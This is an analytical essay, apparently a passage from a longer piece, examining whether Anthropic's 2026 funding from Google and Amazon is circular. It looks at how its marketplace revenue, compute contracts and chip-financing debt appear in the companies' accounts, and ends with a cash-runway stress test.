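By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The $9.4 billion difference is roughly how much more it had spent than earned since its founding. Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic had "spent very little money" is true only of investors' money, because Anthropic had also spent most of what its customers paid it.

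Google and Amazon had invested about $41 billion by that date, $23 billion from Google and $18 billion from Amazon. Without that money, and with everything else unchanged, Anthropic would still have had about $91 billion, enough to pay for more than two years of compute at the third-quarter rate even if every customer stopped paying.

Everything else might not have stayed the same. If Baker is right about the vote of confidence, other investors would have put in less money, and without Amazon's early investment Anthropic might not have survived long enough to raise $141 billion. His argument applies less well to customers' payments. Businesses may find it reassuring that Google owns part of Anthropic, but they pay for Claude according to how much they use, and it is hard to believe they would spend billions of dollars on it for that reason.

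The April deals also came after Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February, in a round led by the Singaporean state investor GIC and the investment firm Coatue. That was almost nine times its compute bill for the first quarter. Anthropic expected its bills to grow, so it had good reasons to want more cash, but in April it could have paid its existing suppliers without Google's $10 billion.

The two comparisons therefore give opposite results for 2026. Google and Amazon together invested about $30 billion in the first nine months of the year, if Google supplied $10 billion of the May funding round, as seems likely. That was 1.6 times Anthropic's compute bill from all suppliers. Their investments could have covered the whole bill, so a critic who looked only at those payments would conclude that all of it was circular.

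But Anthropic did not need its suppliers' money to pay that bill. Its cash and short-term investments barely changed in the third quarter, ending September at $131.9 billion, although compute cost far more than in any earlier quarter. If the suppliers' money mainly added to a reserve, it has not yet created sales for Google Cloud or AWS, though it may when Anthropic's larger commitments fall due.

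This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that Google bought its own cloud revenue in 2026, but weaker evidence against the claim that Google's money helped Anthropic sign such a large contract. A customer with $131.9 billion in reserve can promise to spend more than one with $91 billion, even if it pays this year's bills from sales.

### Selling Claude through Google and Amazon

All of this assumes that Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who are not also its suppliers. That seems doubtful at first, because the prospectus shows that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, about $7.8 billion, came through cloud marketplaces. These are online stores where Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell other companies' software.

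The share of Anthropic's sales made through Google's and Amazon's platforms rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters obtained (龙, 2026, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). These sales came to about $2.16 billion in 2025. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Google and Amazon about $351 million to distribute Claude that year, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales.

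Suppose an insurance company buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. At the 2025 rate, Amazon keeps $16 and passes $84 to Anthropic. Amazon is an Anthropic shareholder, but the $84 came from an insurer that wanted Claude. The sale would be circular only if Amazon had also funded the insurer.

Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the $16 as a sales and marketing cost, which accountants call gross booking. Under net booking, it would record only $84 as revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that US accounting rules permit both approaches. Which one applies depends on the company's role in the sale, and Anthropic says it is the "principal", the party that sets the price and delivers the service.

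Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told its investors and employees that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That estimate is too high for 2025, when removing the $351 million of fees would have lowered revenue by about 8 percent, from $4.6 billion to $4.2 billion. It is more plausible for the run-rate figures Anthropic was publishing by spring 2026. If 48 percent of a $30 billion run rate went through marketplaces and the fee was still 16 percent, the fees would come to $2.3 billion a year.

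The choice of booking method only slightly changes compute's share of revenue. If Anthropic had booked revenue net of the fee, at the 2025 fee rate, compute costs would have been just under 60 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 instead of 55 percent. Its profit and cash would have been the same, because it pays the fee either way.

Anthropic also depends on Google and Amazon to collect payments from customers who buy through their marketplaces. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60 percent of that was due to arrive through Google and Amazon, up from 42 percent a year earlier. The prospectus warns that a dispute or delay could hurt Anthropic's cash flow even where it has a contract directly with the customer, and that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. These risks come from selling through competitors and would exist even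 if Google and Amazon owned no Anthropic shares.

### Selling Claude to Google and Amazon

Zinner found in the prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use or to build into their products. In these sales, a supplier's money becomes Anthropic's revenue. Amazon, for example, could invest in Anthropic, get the money back as payment for AWS and then spend it on Claude. There is nothing wrong with the purchase if Amazon's programmers find Claude useful, but it is weaker evidence of outside demand than a sale to a company with no stake in Anthropic.

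No one has published how much of Anthropic's computing bill its suppliers fund, but Anthropic's customer figures limit how large the amount could be. According to Sacra, no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together accounted for about 25 percent.

Three marketplaces supplied almost half of Anthropic's revenue, so at least one of them must have supplied well over 10 percent. For the 10 percent limit to hold, Anthropic must be counting the businesses that buy through the marketplaces as its customers, rather than the marketplaces themselves. The limit therefore applies to what Google or Amazon buys for itself, so neither can have bought more than about $3.3 billion of Claude in those nine months. The five largest customers bought an average of about $1.7 billion each.

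In 2025, two customers not named in the prospectus each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million. If either was a cloud company, purchases by suppliers made up a larger share of revenue that year than they could have in 2026.

Even on the extreme assumption that the five largest customers in 2026 were all suppliers spending their own money, the remaining customers would have brought in about $25 billion in nine months. Marketplace fees on all of Anthropic's sales, at the 2025 rate, would reduce that to about $22 billion, enough to cover the $18.8 billion compute bill. Anthropic would probably still have needed a couple of billion dollars from investors for salaries and other costs.

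Anthropic almost certainly depends less on its suppliers' money than that. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 on Claude in the year to September, and together they accounted for 74 percent of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26 percent, or roughly $9 billion. Google and Amazon could not have created that much demand by buying Claude themselves.

The defenders are right in the narrow dispute for the first nine months of 2026, because customers other than Google and Amazon paid Anthropic more than its whole compute bill. For 2024 and most of 2025, the critics have the better case, because investors had to pay much of the bill and Amazon had supplied enough money to cover its own part of it.

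### Which figures are missing

The most obvious missing figure is how much Anthropic paid Google and Amazon in 2026. Published accounts of the prospectus give the total compute bill for all suppliers and the minimums for future years, but not the amount paid to each company. The related-party section does not include these amounts because it omits both companies, even though Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3* describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

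Google probably invested about $20 billion in Anthropic in the first nine months of the year, more than the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute from all suppliers. Google therefore probably invested more than Anthropic spent on compute with Google, however the total was divided. Amazon invested $10 billion, which would cover Anthropic's whole AWS bill only if AWS received less than about 53 percent of Anthropic's compute spending.

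The sellers of the $5.0 billion of short-term compute are also unknown. If Google and Amazon sold most of it, they were charging their highest prices to a company they partly own, and more of Anthropic's spending went back to its investors than the long-term contracts suggest. If other companies sold it, a large part of the third-quarter bill went to suppliers that may not have invested in Anthropic.

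It is also unclear how Anthropic divides its compute between training models and serving customers. The split matters because the two costs respond differently when sales weaken. The cost of serving customers should fall if they make fewer requests, unless Anthropic has committed to pay for the capacity anyway. Anthropic decides on training in advance, and could cut it only by risking that Claude falls behind its competitors. If most of the $18.8 billion went on training, customers were also paying for a large investment in future models, and Anthropic had more spending it could cut without turning customers away.

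## How the deals appear in Alphabet's and Amazon's accounts

Critics also say that Google and Amazon count the same dollar twice in their accounts. *The AI Money Loop*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that both companies receive Anthropic's payments for computing and also report a profit when their new investment raises the value of the Anthropic shares they already own.

Most of this is right as a description of the accounts. Whether it amounts to double counting depends on what each entry measures, and the accounting rules differ for shares, loans and cloud contracts.

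### What the companies record, and when

When Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic shares, its cash falls and its investments rise by that amount, so its profit does not change. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) put the original cost of its main group of unlisted shares at $47.6 billion on 30 June, up from $28.4 billion at the end of 2025. The $19.2 billion increase fits the roughly $20 billion that Google probably invested in Anthropic in those months.

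Google generally records cloud revenue when the customer uses the computing, even if the customer has paid in advance. Until then, the contracted amount is part of the backlog, unless the customer can cancel the contract. The backlog adds nothing to profit. As Google delivers the computing, the amount moves from the backlog to revenue.

Alphabet values shares that trade on a stock market at their market price on the last day of each quarter. It keeps most unlisted shares at cost until similar shares in the same company sell at a different price, then adjusts their value to match. It records both kinds of change in non-operating income, which is separate from operating income, the profit from running the business. Google Cloud's revenue and operating profit therefore never include a gain on Anthropic's shares.

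Amazon accounts for its preferred shares in Anthropic in much the same way, but it treats its convertible notes differently. According to its first-quarter report (Amazon, 2026), it revalues the notes every quarter and records the change in shareholders' equity, outside profit. When some of the notes convert into shares, Amazon moves the gain on them into profit. A rise in Anthropic's value can therefore appear in Amazon's profit months or years later.

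Alphabet had a $20 billion funding commitment to the unnamed "private company" that Cape Fear Advisors matched to Anthropic. Alphabet treats the commitment as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, so it can affect Alphabet's profit even before it invests the money. Alphabet recorded a $457 million loss on the commitment in the second quarter.

### $10 billion out and $10 billion back

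Google Cloud made $11.12 billion of operating income on $30.71 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 36.2 percent. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends all of it on Google Cloud. Suppose also that Google earns the same margin on that spending, pays its costs in cash as they arise, and owes no tax, and that Anthropic's share price doubles. The price rose slightly more than that between February and May 2026.

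| Step | Google's cash afterwards | Value of its Anthropic shares | Effect on reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $10.0 billion | None | None |
| Google buys the shares | None | $10.0 billion | None |
| Anthropic buys $10 billion of computing, which costs Google $6.4 billion to supply | $3.6 billion | $10.0 billion | $3.6 billion of operating income |
| The share price doubles | $3.6 billion | $20.0 billion | $10.0 billion of unrealised gain |

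Google has earned $3.6 billion after spending $6.4 billion to supply the computing, and it has recorded a $10 billion gain on its Anthropic shares. It reports a profit of $13.6 billion, yet it has $6.4 billion less cash than it started with.

None of these entries counts the same profit twice. Google sold computing for more than it cost and owns shares that have risen in price. But critics distrust the result because the original $10 billion never appears as an expense, so the profit depends on the shares being worth at least what Google paid. If the shares turned out to be worthless, Google would have supplied $6.4 billion of computing and been paid only with its own money.

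Google's margin on Anthropic's contract may be lower than this average. At 20 percent, Google would earn $2 billion on the same sale. Alphabet reports the cost of developing Google's general AI models separately from Google Cloud's results.

Google pays for its chips and buildings before it rents them out, but the accounts spread that cost over several years. A fast-growing cloud business can therefore report large profits while it uses up cash. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet had $40.6 billion of operating income in the third quarter but negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, after spending $51.4 billion on construction and equipment.

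### Gains and losses in 2026

The table sets the companies' operating income beside their gains on shares. All the figures are before tax.

| Quarter of 2026 | Alphabet's operating income | Alphabet's gain or loss on all shares | Anthropic's part of it | Amazon's operating income | Amazon's gain on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $39.7 billion | $36.9 billion gain | Most of it | $23.9 billion | $16.8 billion |
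| Second | $40.8 billion | $99.0 billion gain | Perhaps $50 billion | $27.5 billion | About $50 billion |
| Third | $40.6 billion | $8.7 billion loss | Probably very little | $28.1 billion | $0.04 billion |

Amazon's first-quarter figure is the easiest to interpret because the company named Anthropic and broke the figure down. Amazon raised the value of its preferred shares in Anthropic by $12.3 billion after the February funding round. The other $4.5 billion came from notes that converted into shares, and Amazon had already recorded much of that increase in shareholders' equity.

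flyingpenguin describes the $16.8 billion as more than half of Amazon's pre-tax income, which is too high. Amazon (2026), in its first-quarter results, reported operating income of $23.9 billion, so the gain was about 41 percent of the two combined. It was more than half of Amazon's $30.3 billion net income, but net income is what remains after tax.

Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter, "primarily from our investments in Anthropic". Anthropic's part can be estimated from Amazon's preferred shares in the company, whose value in Amazon's accounts rose from $32.0 billion at the end of March to $92.5 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon bought another $10 billion of shares in between, so about $50 billion of the rise came from revaluation. Nearly all of that belongs to the second quarter, because Amazon adjusted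 the value by only $39 million in the third.

Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) warned in *Amazon postQ* that Amazon's unusually large earnings surprise "should be viewed in context" because of this income. AWS's operating income excludes gains on Anthropic's shares but includes whatever AWS earned by selling computing to Anthropic. It rose much more steadily, from $14.2 billion in the first quarter to $16.6 billion in the second and $17.8 billion in the third.

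Alphabet's second-quarter gain of $99.0 billion is harder to divide by company. Alphabet attributed it mainly to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, and to "a private company", almost certainly Anthropic. About $77.4 billion of the gain was on unlisted shares and $21.4 billion on listed and other shares. SpaceX was also unlisted for most of the quarter, so the $77.4 billion cannot all be assigned to Anthropic.

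By a rough estimate, Anthropic accounts for about half of the $99.0 billion and SpaceX for most of the rest. Alphabet still held $87.9 billion of unlisted shares that it had repriced during the quarter. Working back from the 13.4 percent of Anthropic that Google owned after the IPO, its shares would have been worth almost exactly that much at the May price, excluding those it bought in May. Amazon's accounts imply that its preferred shares in Anthropic rose to about 2.4 times their previous value in the same quarter. If Google's did too, they were worth about $37 billion beforehand and gained about $50 billion.

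Anthropic had little to do with Alphabet's $8.7 billion investment loss in the third quarter. In *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Ashkenazi attributed the loss primarily to a fall in SpaceX's share price. Alphabet held $94.1 billion of SpaceX shares at the start of the quarter, and the price fell about 11.7 percent over the quarter. That implies a loss of about $11 billion on SpaceX alone, so Alphabet's other holdings must have gained a little overall. The $8.7 billion loss also lowered Alphabet's tax bill by $1.9 billion, so it reduced net income by $6.7 billion.

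Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, called the SpaceX loss "accounting noise". That is reasonable, but investors who ignore the loss should ignore the gains too. Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's gains on shares came to about $127 billion before tax, slightly more than the $121 billion it earned from running its businesses. A price-to-earnings ratio that includes those gains would make Alphabet look much cheaper than it is.

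The fourth quarter will probably bring another large gain. Anthropic's IPO price of $83 was 41 percent above the $58.90 that investors paid in May, adjusted for a later share split. Amazon also converted more of its notes at the IPO, which moves some of their accumulated gain into profit. These gains would shrink or disappear if Anthropic's shares fell far enough by 31 December. Because Anthropic's shares now have a public price, the two companies' profits can rise and fall with Anthropic every quarter, as Alphabet's did with SpaceX.

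### Why the same notes have two values

At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes $15.7 billion higher than Anthropic did. The notes had no market price, so each company had to estimate their value. The notes could convert into about 1.84 billion shares, so Amazon's estimate works out to $79.44 a share and Anthropic's to $70.91.

According to its filing, Amazon bases its estimate on recent sales of Anthropic's securities, the likely timing of an IPO, other share sales it expects, and a discount because it cannot easily sell the notes. Careful accountants could disagree about any of these, especially seven weeks before an IPO.

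Anthropic's value also reflects its own credit risk, but this can explain less than half of the $15.7 billion gap. The notes were valuable because they could be converted into shares. The debt itself was only $6.2 billion, so credit risk could account for no more than that, even if lenders had expected Anthropic to repay nothing.

Different expectations about the IPO are a more likely explanation, though neither company has confirmed this. Anthropic's value was just inside the $70 to $78 price range it later proposed for the IPO, and Amazon's was slightly above it. The final price of $83 was higher than both values, but closer to Amazon's.

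Amazon also used two different prices for its own holdings. It valued its preferred shares at about $56.40 each, adjusted for the split, but used $79.44 for the notes. The difference comes from accounting rules, which required Amazon to estimate a current value for the notes but let it revalue the preferred shares only when a new transaction supplied a price. The last such transaction was in May. At $79.44 each, the preferred shares would have been worth about $38 billion more.

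Outsiders had an even harder time valuing Amazon's stake, because Amazon had not disclosed how many shares its notes could convert into. In June, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) cited estimates of $135 billion to $160 billion at Anthropic's latest valuation. At May's price, all the shares that Amazon held or could obtain from its notes would have been worth about $205 billion.

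When Anthropic becomes more valuable, Amazon records a gain on its Anthropic notes and Anthropic records an offsetting loss, because the notes it owes are worth more. Anthropic's charge for this was $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The charge used no cash and does not measure whether Claude is profitable, but it makes Anthropic's net loss enormous. Gains on shares have no such offset, since a company does not record a loss when its own shares rise.

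### How much of the backlog is Anthropic's

Alphabet's total backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Almost all of it belongs to Google Cloud, which accounted for $513.9 billion of the $519.5 billion total in June. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $121.3 billion would be about 21 percent of the September figure. The true share is probably a little lower, because Anthropic had already used some of the computing and did not raise the minimum until November.

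Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter, rising by more than $200 billion. If Alphabet immediately included the hosting agreement that Google and Anthropic signed in March, Anthropic may account for about half of the increase. Part of the rise also came from Alphabet starting to count contracts of a year or less that quarter.

Anthropic's share is also larger in the later years of the backlog. In June, Alphabet expected to deliver just over half of its backlog within 24 months, while Anthropic's contract runs until 2033. If Anthropic bought its minimum at an even pace, it would have about $84 billion left to spend in mid-2028, roughly a third of what Alphabet expected to deliver after that date. If its purchases start slowly, the share would be higher. An investor who uses the backlog as evidence of demand in 2029 or 2030 is therefore relying on Anthropic much more than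 its 21 percent share of the whole backlog suggests.

Google partly owns another customer in the backlog besides Anthropic. Rijo found a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake.

AWS's backlog was $364 billion at the end of March, before Anthropic signed its larger contract. By the end of September it had reached $578 billion, according to 鲍's (2026) account of Amazon's earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum is at most 19 percent of that, and could explain about half of the increase since March. OpenAI had promised AWS another $138 billion, or up to 24 percent. Two companies in which Amazon has invested therefore account for as much as 43 percent of AWS's backlog.

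These figures help check Alberto's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic make up roughly half of a $2 trillion backlog at four cloud companies. He counted $688 billion in spending commitments from OpenAI and $330 billion from Anthropic, which is about half. But his Anthropic total includes the reported $200 billion for Google, while the prospectus gives a minimum of $121.3 billion. It also includes the April contract with Amazon, which was not yet in AWS's published backlog.

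Based on the prospectus figures, and with the Amazon contract also added to the backlog, the two companies owe about $950 billion of the $2.11 trillion total, or 45 percent. This is still an upper estimate, because some of the computing had already been delivered and left the backlog. The backlog is concentrated in these two companies, though slightly less than Alberto claims.

The $950 billion figure is weaker evidence of circular financing. OpenAI accounts for nearly three-quarters of it, and OpenAI's largest contract, worth $300 billion, is with Oracle, which flyingpenguin notes is not an OpenAI shareholder. Without that contract, what OpenAI and Anthropic owe their own investors is about 31 percent of the total backlog.

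### Which charges of double counting hold

Under the accounting rules, Google is not turning its own investment into revenue, provided that the Anthropic shares it bought were worth what it paid. Alphabet must subtract cash incentives for customers from its revenue, so if Google had given Anthropic $10 billion to spend on Google Cloud, it could not have reported that money as revenue when Anthropic spent it. Google instead received shares for its money, and it did not overpay for them.

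Alphabet also has to consider whether agreements it makes with a customer at the same time are really a single agreement. This matters for Anthropic because the share purchase and the hosting agreement both date from March. If Google got the shares at a discount in return for supplying scarce chips, some of its later gain on the shares was really payment for computing, and its reported cloud revenue would be too low. Alphabet does not name Anthropic in its filings, so outsiders cannot see how it dealt with this question.

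Reporting both cloud revenue and a gain on Anthropic shares is not double counting, because the revenue is payment for a service, while the gain reflects what investors expect Anthropic to be worth after it has paid its suppliers. But the two can have a common cause. For example, a large supply of chips lets Anthropic sell more Claude, which raises both Google's cloud revenue and the value of its stake in Anthropic. Bad news about Claude would lower both, so they are not independent signs of success.

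Robert Willens's objection about who set the price before the IPO is stronger, because accounting rules let a company revalue unlisted shares after a funding round it took part in. But other investors supplied most of the money in the May round, which produced the largest gains. That also contradicts flyingpenguin's claim that the circle contains "no new outside money".

Adding Anthropic's revenue to Google Cloud's counts some of the same money twice. If a business pays Anthropic $100 for Claude, and Anthropic pays Google $40 for the computing, the two companies report $140 of revenue between them, although the customer spent only $100. This happens in every supply chain, and each company's accounts are correct. But a total for "AI revenue" that includes both companies overstates how much customers are spending on AI, and would do so even if Google had never bought shares in Anthropic.

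## What happens if Anthropic's revenue falls short

If Claude's sales fall short, lenders and Broadcom could lose money along with Google and Amazon. Between June and October 2026, investment funds and banks agreed to lend about $97.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic. Broadcom, which sells the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' possible losses, and Google made similar promises for the data centres. The debt makes it much more important that Anthropic's revenue arrives on time, because lenders expect payment on fixed dates, whereas shareholders can wait for a share price to recover.

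### Borrowing to rent Google's chips

The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced the first of these financings on 9 June with Broadcom and Blackstone, another investment firm. A separate company is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. If Anthropic failed before then, the lenders would have less than the full $34.5 billion at risk.

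Suppose instead that Anthropic stopped paying when the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding. Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If the chips sold for half of what the lenders had advanced, about $17.3 billion, the senior lenders would receive all of it because they are paid first. They are owed $30 billion, so Broadcom would pay them the missing $12.7 billion, which is within its $29 billion limit. The junior lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion.

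The resale price of the AI chips matters a great deal and would probably be low. Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and other companies would then have little use for second-hand chips.

### Google's promise to pay the rent

Anthropic is putting the chips in five data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, which it rents through a company called Fluidstack. At each site, a developer's project company borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which pays the project company, which repays its lenders. Epoch AI counted about $15.2 billion of debt across the five sites, which have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

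Google agreed to cover the lease payments if Fluidstack defaults or goes bankrupt, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026). Broadcom supports the chip debt, which is about $35 billion, although that figure appears in the headline as financing supported by Google.

The details differ by site. At Lake Mariner, near Buffalo, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent through its project companies. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's obligation begins only when each lease does, so TeraWulf bears the risk of not finishing the buildings.

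Google has formally guaranteed Fluidstack's rent, not Anthropic's. In practice the difference is small, because Fluidstack would struggle to pay for these buildings if Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack. The five sites presumably account for part of the $44 billion of lease payments Google has guaranteed.

### Will lenders keep funding it?

In August 2026, Epoch AI studied whether a shortage of financing would slow the growth of AI computing. It used the $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025 as a test case, because Anthropic, with run-rate revenue then below $9 billion, could not have paid for the plan itself. Epoch AI used company disclosures to trace who lent the money, whose payments would repay it and who would step in after a default. It then compared the interest rates on debt with and without Broadcom's support.

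Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. Lenders not protected by Broadcom's promise charge 2.75 percentage points more interest than the main protected group. Applying that higher rate to the protected group's $24 billion would add $660 million a year in interest. Epoch AI treats this as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth, because the protected lenders are also first in line for repayment.

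The study is good evidence that investors will lend to projects like these, but it cannot show that they will be repaid. Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold soon after the plan began, so the guarantees have not yet been tested.

A second financing soon tested Epoch AI's conclusion again. 鲍's *黑石拟牵头360亿美元融资，Anthropic与谷歌的资金闭环再扩一环* relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 August that Blackstone was sounding out investors about lending at least $36 billion. Less than three weeks later, Dina's *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (2026) put the figure above $60 billion. The lenders announced a final total of $63 billion on 26 October in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). The structure is much the same as before, and deliveries should begin in 2027.

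Lenders took more risk this time and charged more for it. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reported that about $43.5 billion of the debt is senior, and Broadcom's support is limited to that amount. The other $19.5 billion is unprotected and makes up 31 percent of the total, compared with 13 percent in the first financing. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield on chip financing* reported that Blackstone's funds were to lend $9 billion, and *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) reported that they would earn more than 10 percent. The unprotected lenders in June accepted 8.5 percent. This supports Epoch AI's view that the money is available, though Anthropic has to pay more for it.

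The banks plan to resell about half of the senior debt to investors in investment-grade bonds, according to 金融界's *博通与美银黑石等达成630亿美元交易，为Anthropic采购芯片提供融资* (2026). The safety of this debt depends largely on Broadcom, which has now promised to cover up to $72.5 billion across the two financings. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time.

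金融界's *黑石欲再筹360亿美元押注Anthropic!* (2026) argued that deals like these move the risk of non-payment from the AI company to lenders, chip suppliers and guarantors, rather than removing it. That is only partly right, because Anthropic still owes the rent. More companies now share the risk, including some that have never owned Anthropic shares.

### Paying rent with more debt

Broadcom's own $42 billion loan to Anthropic can only cover chip rent. Anthropic can draw on it when a quarter's rent is due by giving Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, instead of cash. Rijo found that the notes carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. The rate rises to 13 percent on notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract, and at that rate the same note would grow to about $1.90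 billion.

The notes could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion TPU lease, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The $63 billion financing may pay for some of the same equipment, so adding the two amounts could count that equipment twice. Broadcom can have another lender take its place, and the notes can convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO.

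The notes would help in a mild slump, because Anthropic could keep its chips and postpone the rent. They are less dependable in a severe one, because Anthropic warned in its prospectus that certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payable immediately and restrict its use of the notes. Anthropic would therefore need to use them before it missed a payment.

### $900 billion of promises

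Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in its amendment of 10 November, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the larger figure includes the smaller one, payments after the first year will average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Almost all of the remaining $449 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

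Some contracts would be much easier to leave than others. The table lists the largest ones for which Anthropic or its suppliers have disclosed terms.

| Contract | Amount | If Anthropic needs less computing |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud minimum | $121.3 billion | It must pay the shortfall |
| Amazon cloud minimum | $110.0 billion | It must pay the shortfall |
| Broadcom equipment leases | $161.2 billion in October | It still owes the rent |
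| Microsoft cloud contract | About $45 billion | It can cancel only parts that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI agreements | Up to $120.5 billion | It can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| More TPU capacity, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | The cost depends on delivery, prices and other conditions |

These contracts total about $558 billion, excluding the TPU capacity in the last row, which Anthropic does not count among its obligations. The rest of the $900.9 billion includes smaller cloud contracts and long building leases. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease with TeraWulf for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028.

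The SpaceX contract is the main one that Anthropic could drop. In May it was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October the two companies' agreements had reached the $120.5 billion in the table. If Anthropic counted that full amount in its obligations, it could cancel about 13 percent of those obligations. SpaceX has the same right to leave, so Anthropic could lose this capacity when it badly needs it.

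### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Many of them can use less, or leave, with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue yet to come, enough to cover about eight weeks of the payments due in the year starting in September.

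Customers' freedom to change their usage has worked in Anthropic's favour so far. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent in September, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But the same freedom lets them cut their spending quickly, particularly if a competitor offers a similar model for less.

Anthropic has been encouraging large customers to sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum payments in return for lower prices. This makes its revenue more predictable but lowers what it earns from each unit of computing.

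### How long the money would last

If its revenue fell short, Anthropic could draw on an estimated $235 billion of cash and short-term investments, after IPO fees. It held $131.9 billion at the end of September and raised another $26 billion in November's private sale. In its amendment of 17 November, Anthropic planned an IPO of 825 million shares, including about 24 million to be sold by existing shareholders. The Associated Press later reported that the offering had grown to 980 million shares at $83. If existing shareholders sold no more than planned, Anthropic received about $79 billion from the IPO before fees.

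The test starts on 1 October 2026 and assumes that Anthropic pays all its obligations on the schedule above, spread evenly after the first year. Salaries and other cash costs add $18 billion a year, an estimate based on the third-quarter results. The test assumes no new investment, Broadcom notes or cancelled contracts. Revenue either stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year or falls immediately from that level.

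| Revenue | Yearly revenue | Shortfall in the first year | Shortfall in each later year | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | $68 billion | $21 billion | $67 billion | Around the end of 2030 |
| Falls 30 percent | $47 billion | $41 billion | $88 billion | Around the end of 2029 |
| Falls 50 percent | $34 billion | $55 billion | $101 billion | Mid-2029 |

A 50 percent fall in Anthropic's revenue would be severe but has a precedent in the telecom bust, when Lucent's revenue fell by 57 percent in two years. If its revenue halved, Anthropic could still pay its bills for well over two years, mostly because it raised so much money in 2026.

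Lower sales would save Anthropic very little on computing. Kahn puts the direct cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Kahn also puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, but that figure probably includes other research costs, because it exceeds Anthropic's entire compute bill of about $9 billion. If customers made fewer requests, Anthropic could use the spare chips for research, but it would still have to pay for them.

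The first case in the table is the most worrying because Anthropic would run out of money even if its revenue didn't fall. To cover its costs after September 2027, it would need about $135 billion in revenue a year, twice the third-quarter rate. Revenue would reach that level after two more quarters of 47 percent growth, as in the third quarter. If growth slowed to 10 percent a quarter, revenue would get there in about mid-2028, after Anthropic had used only about $13 billion of its cash. Anthropic can therefore withstand a large slowdown but not several years without growth.

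Cancelling the SpaceX contract would make Anthropic's cash in the 50 percent case last until the spring of 2030 instead of mid-2029, assuming about $100 billion of the contract's cost falls between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Broadcom's notes could postpone another $42 billion, equal to about five months of the shortfall. Anthropic could still receive Amazon's remaining $15 billion, but Google could probably withhold its last $10 billion.

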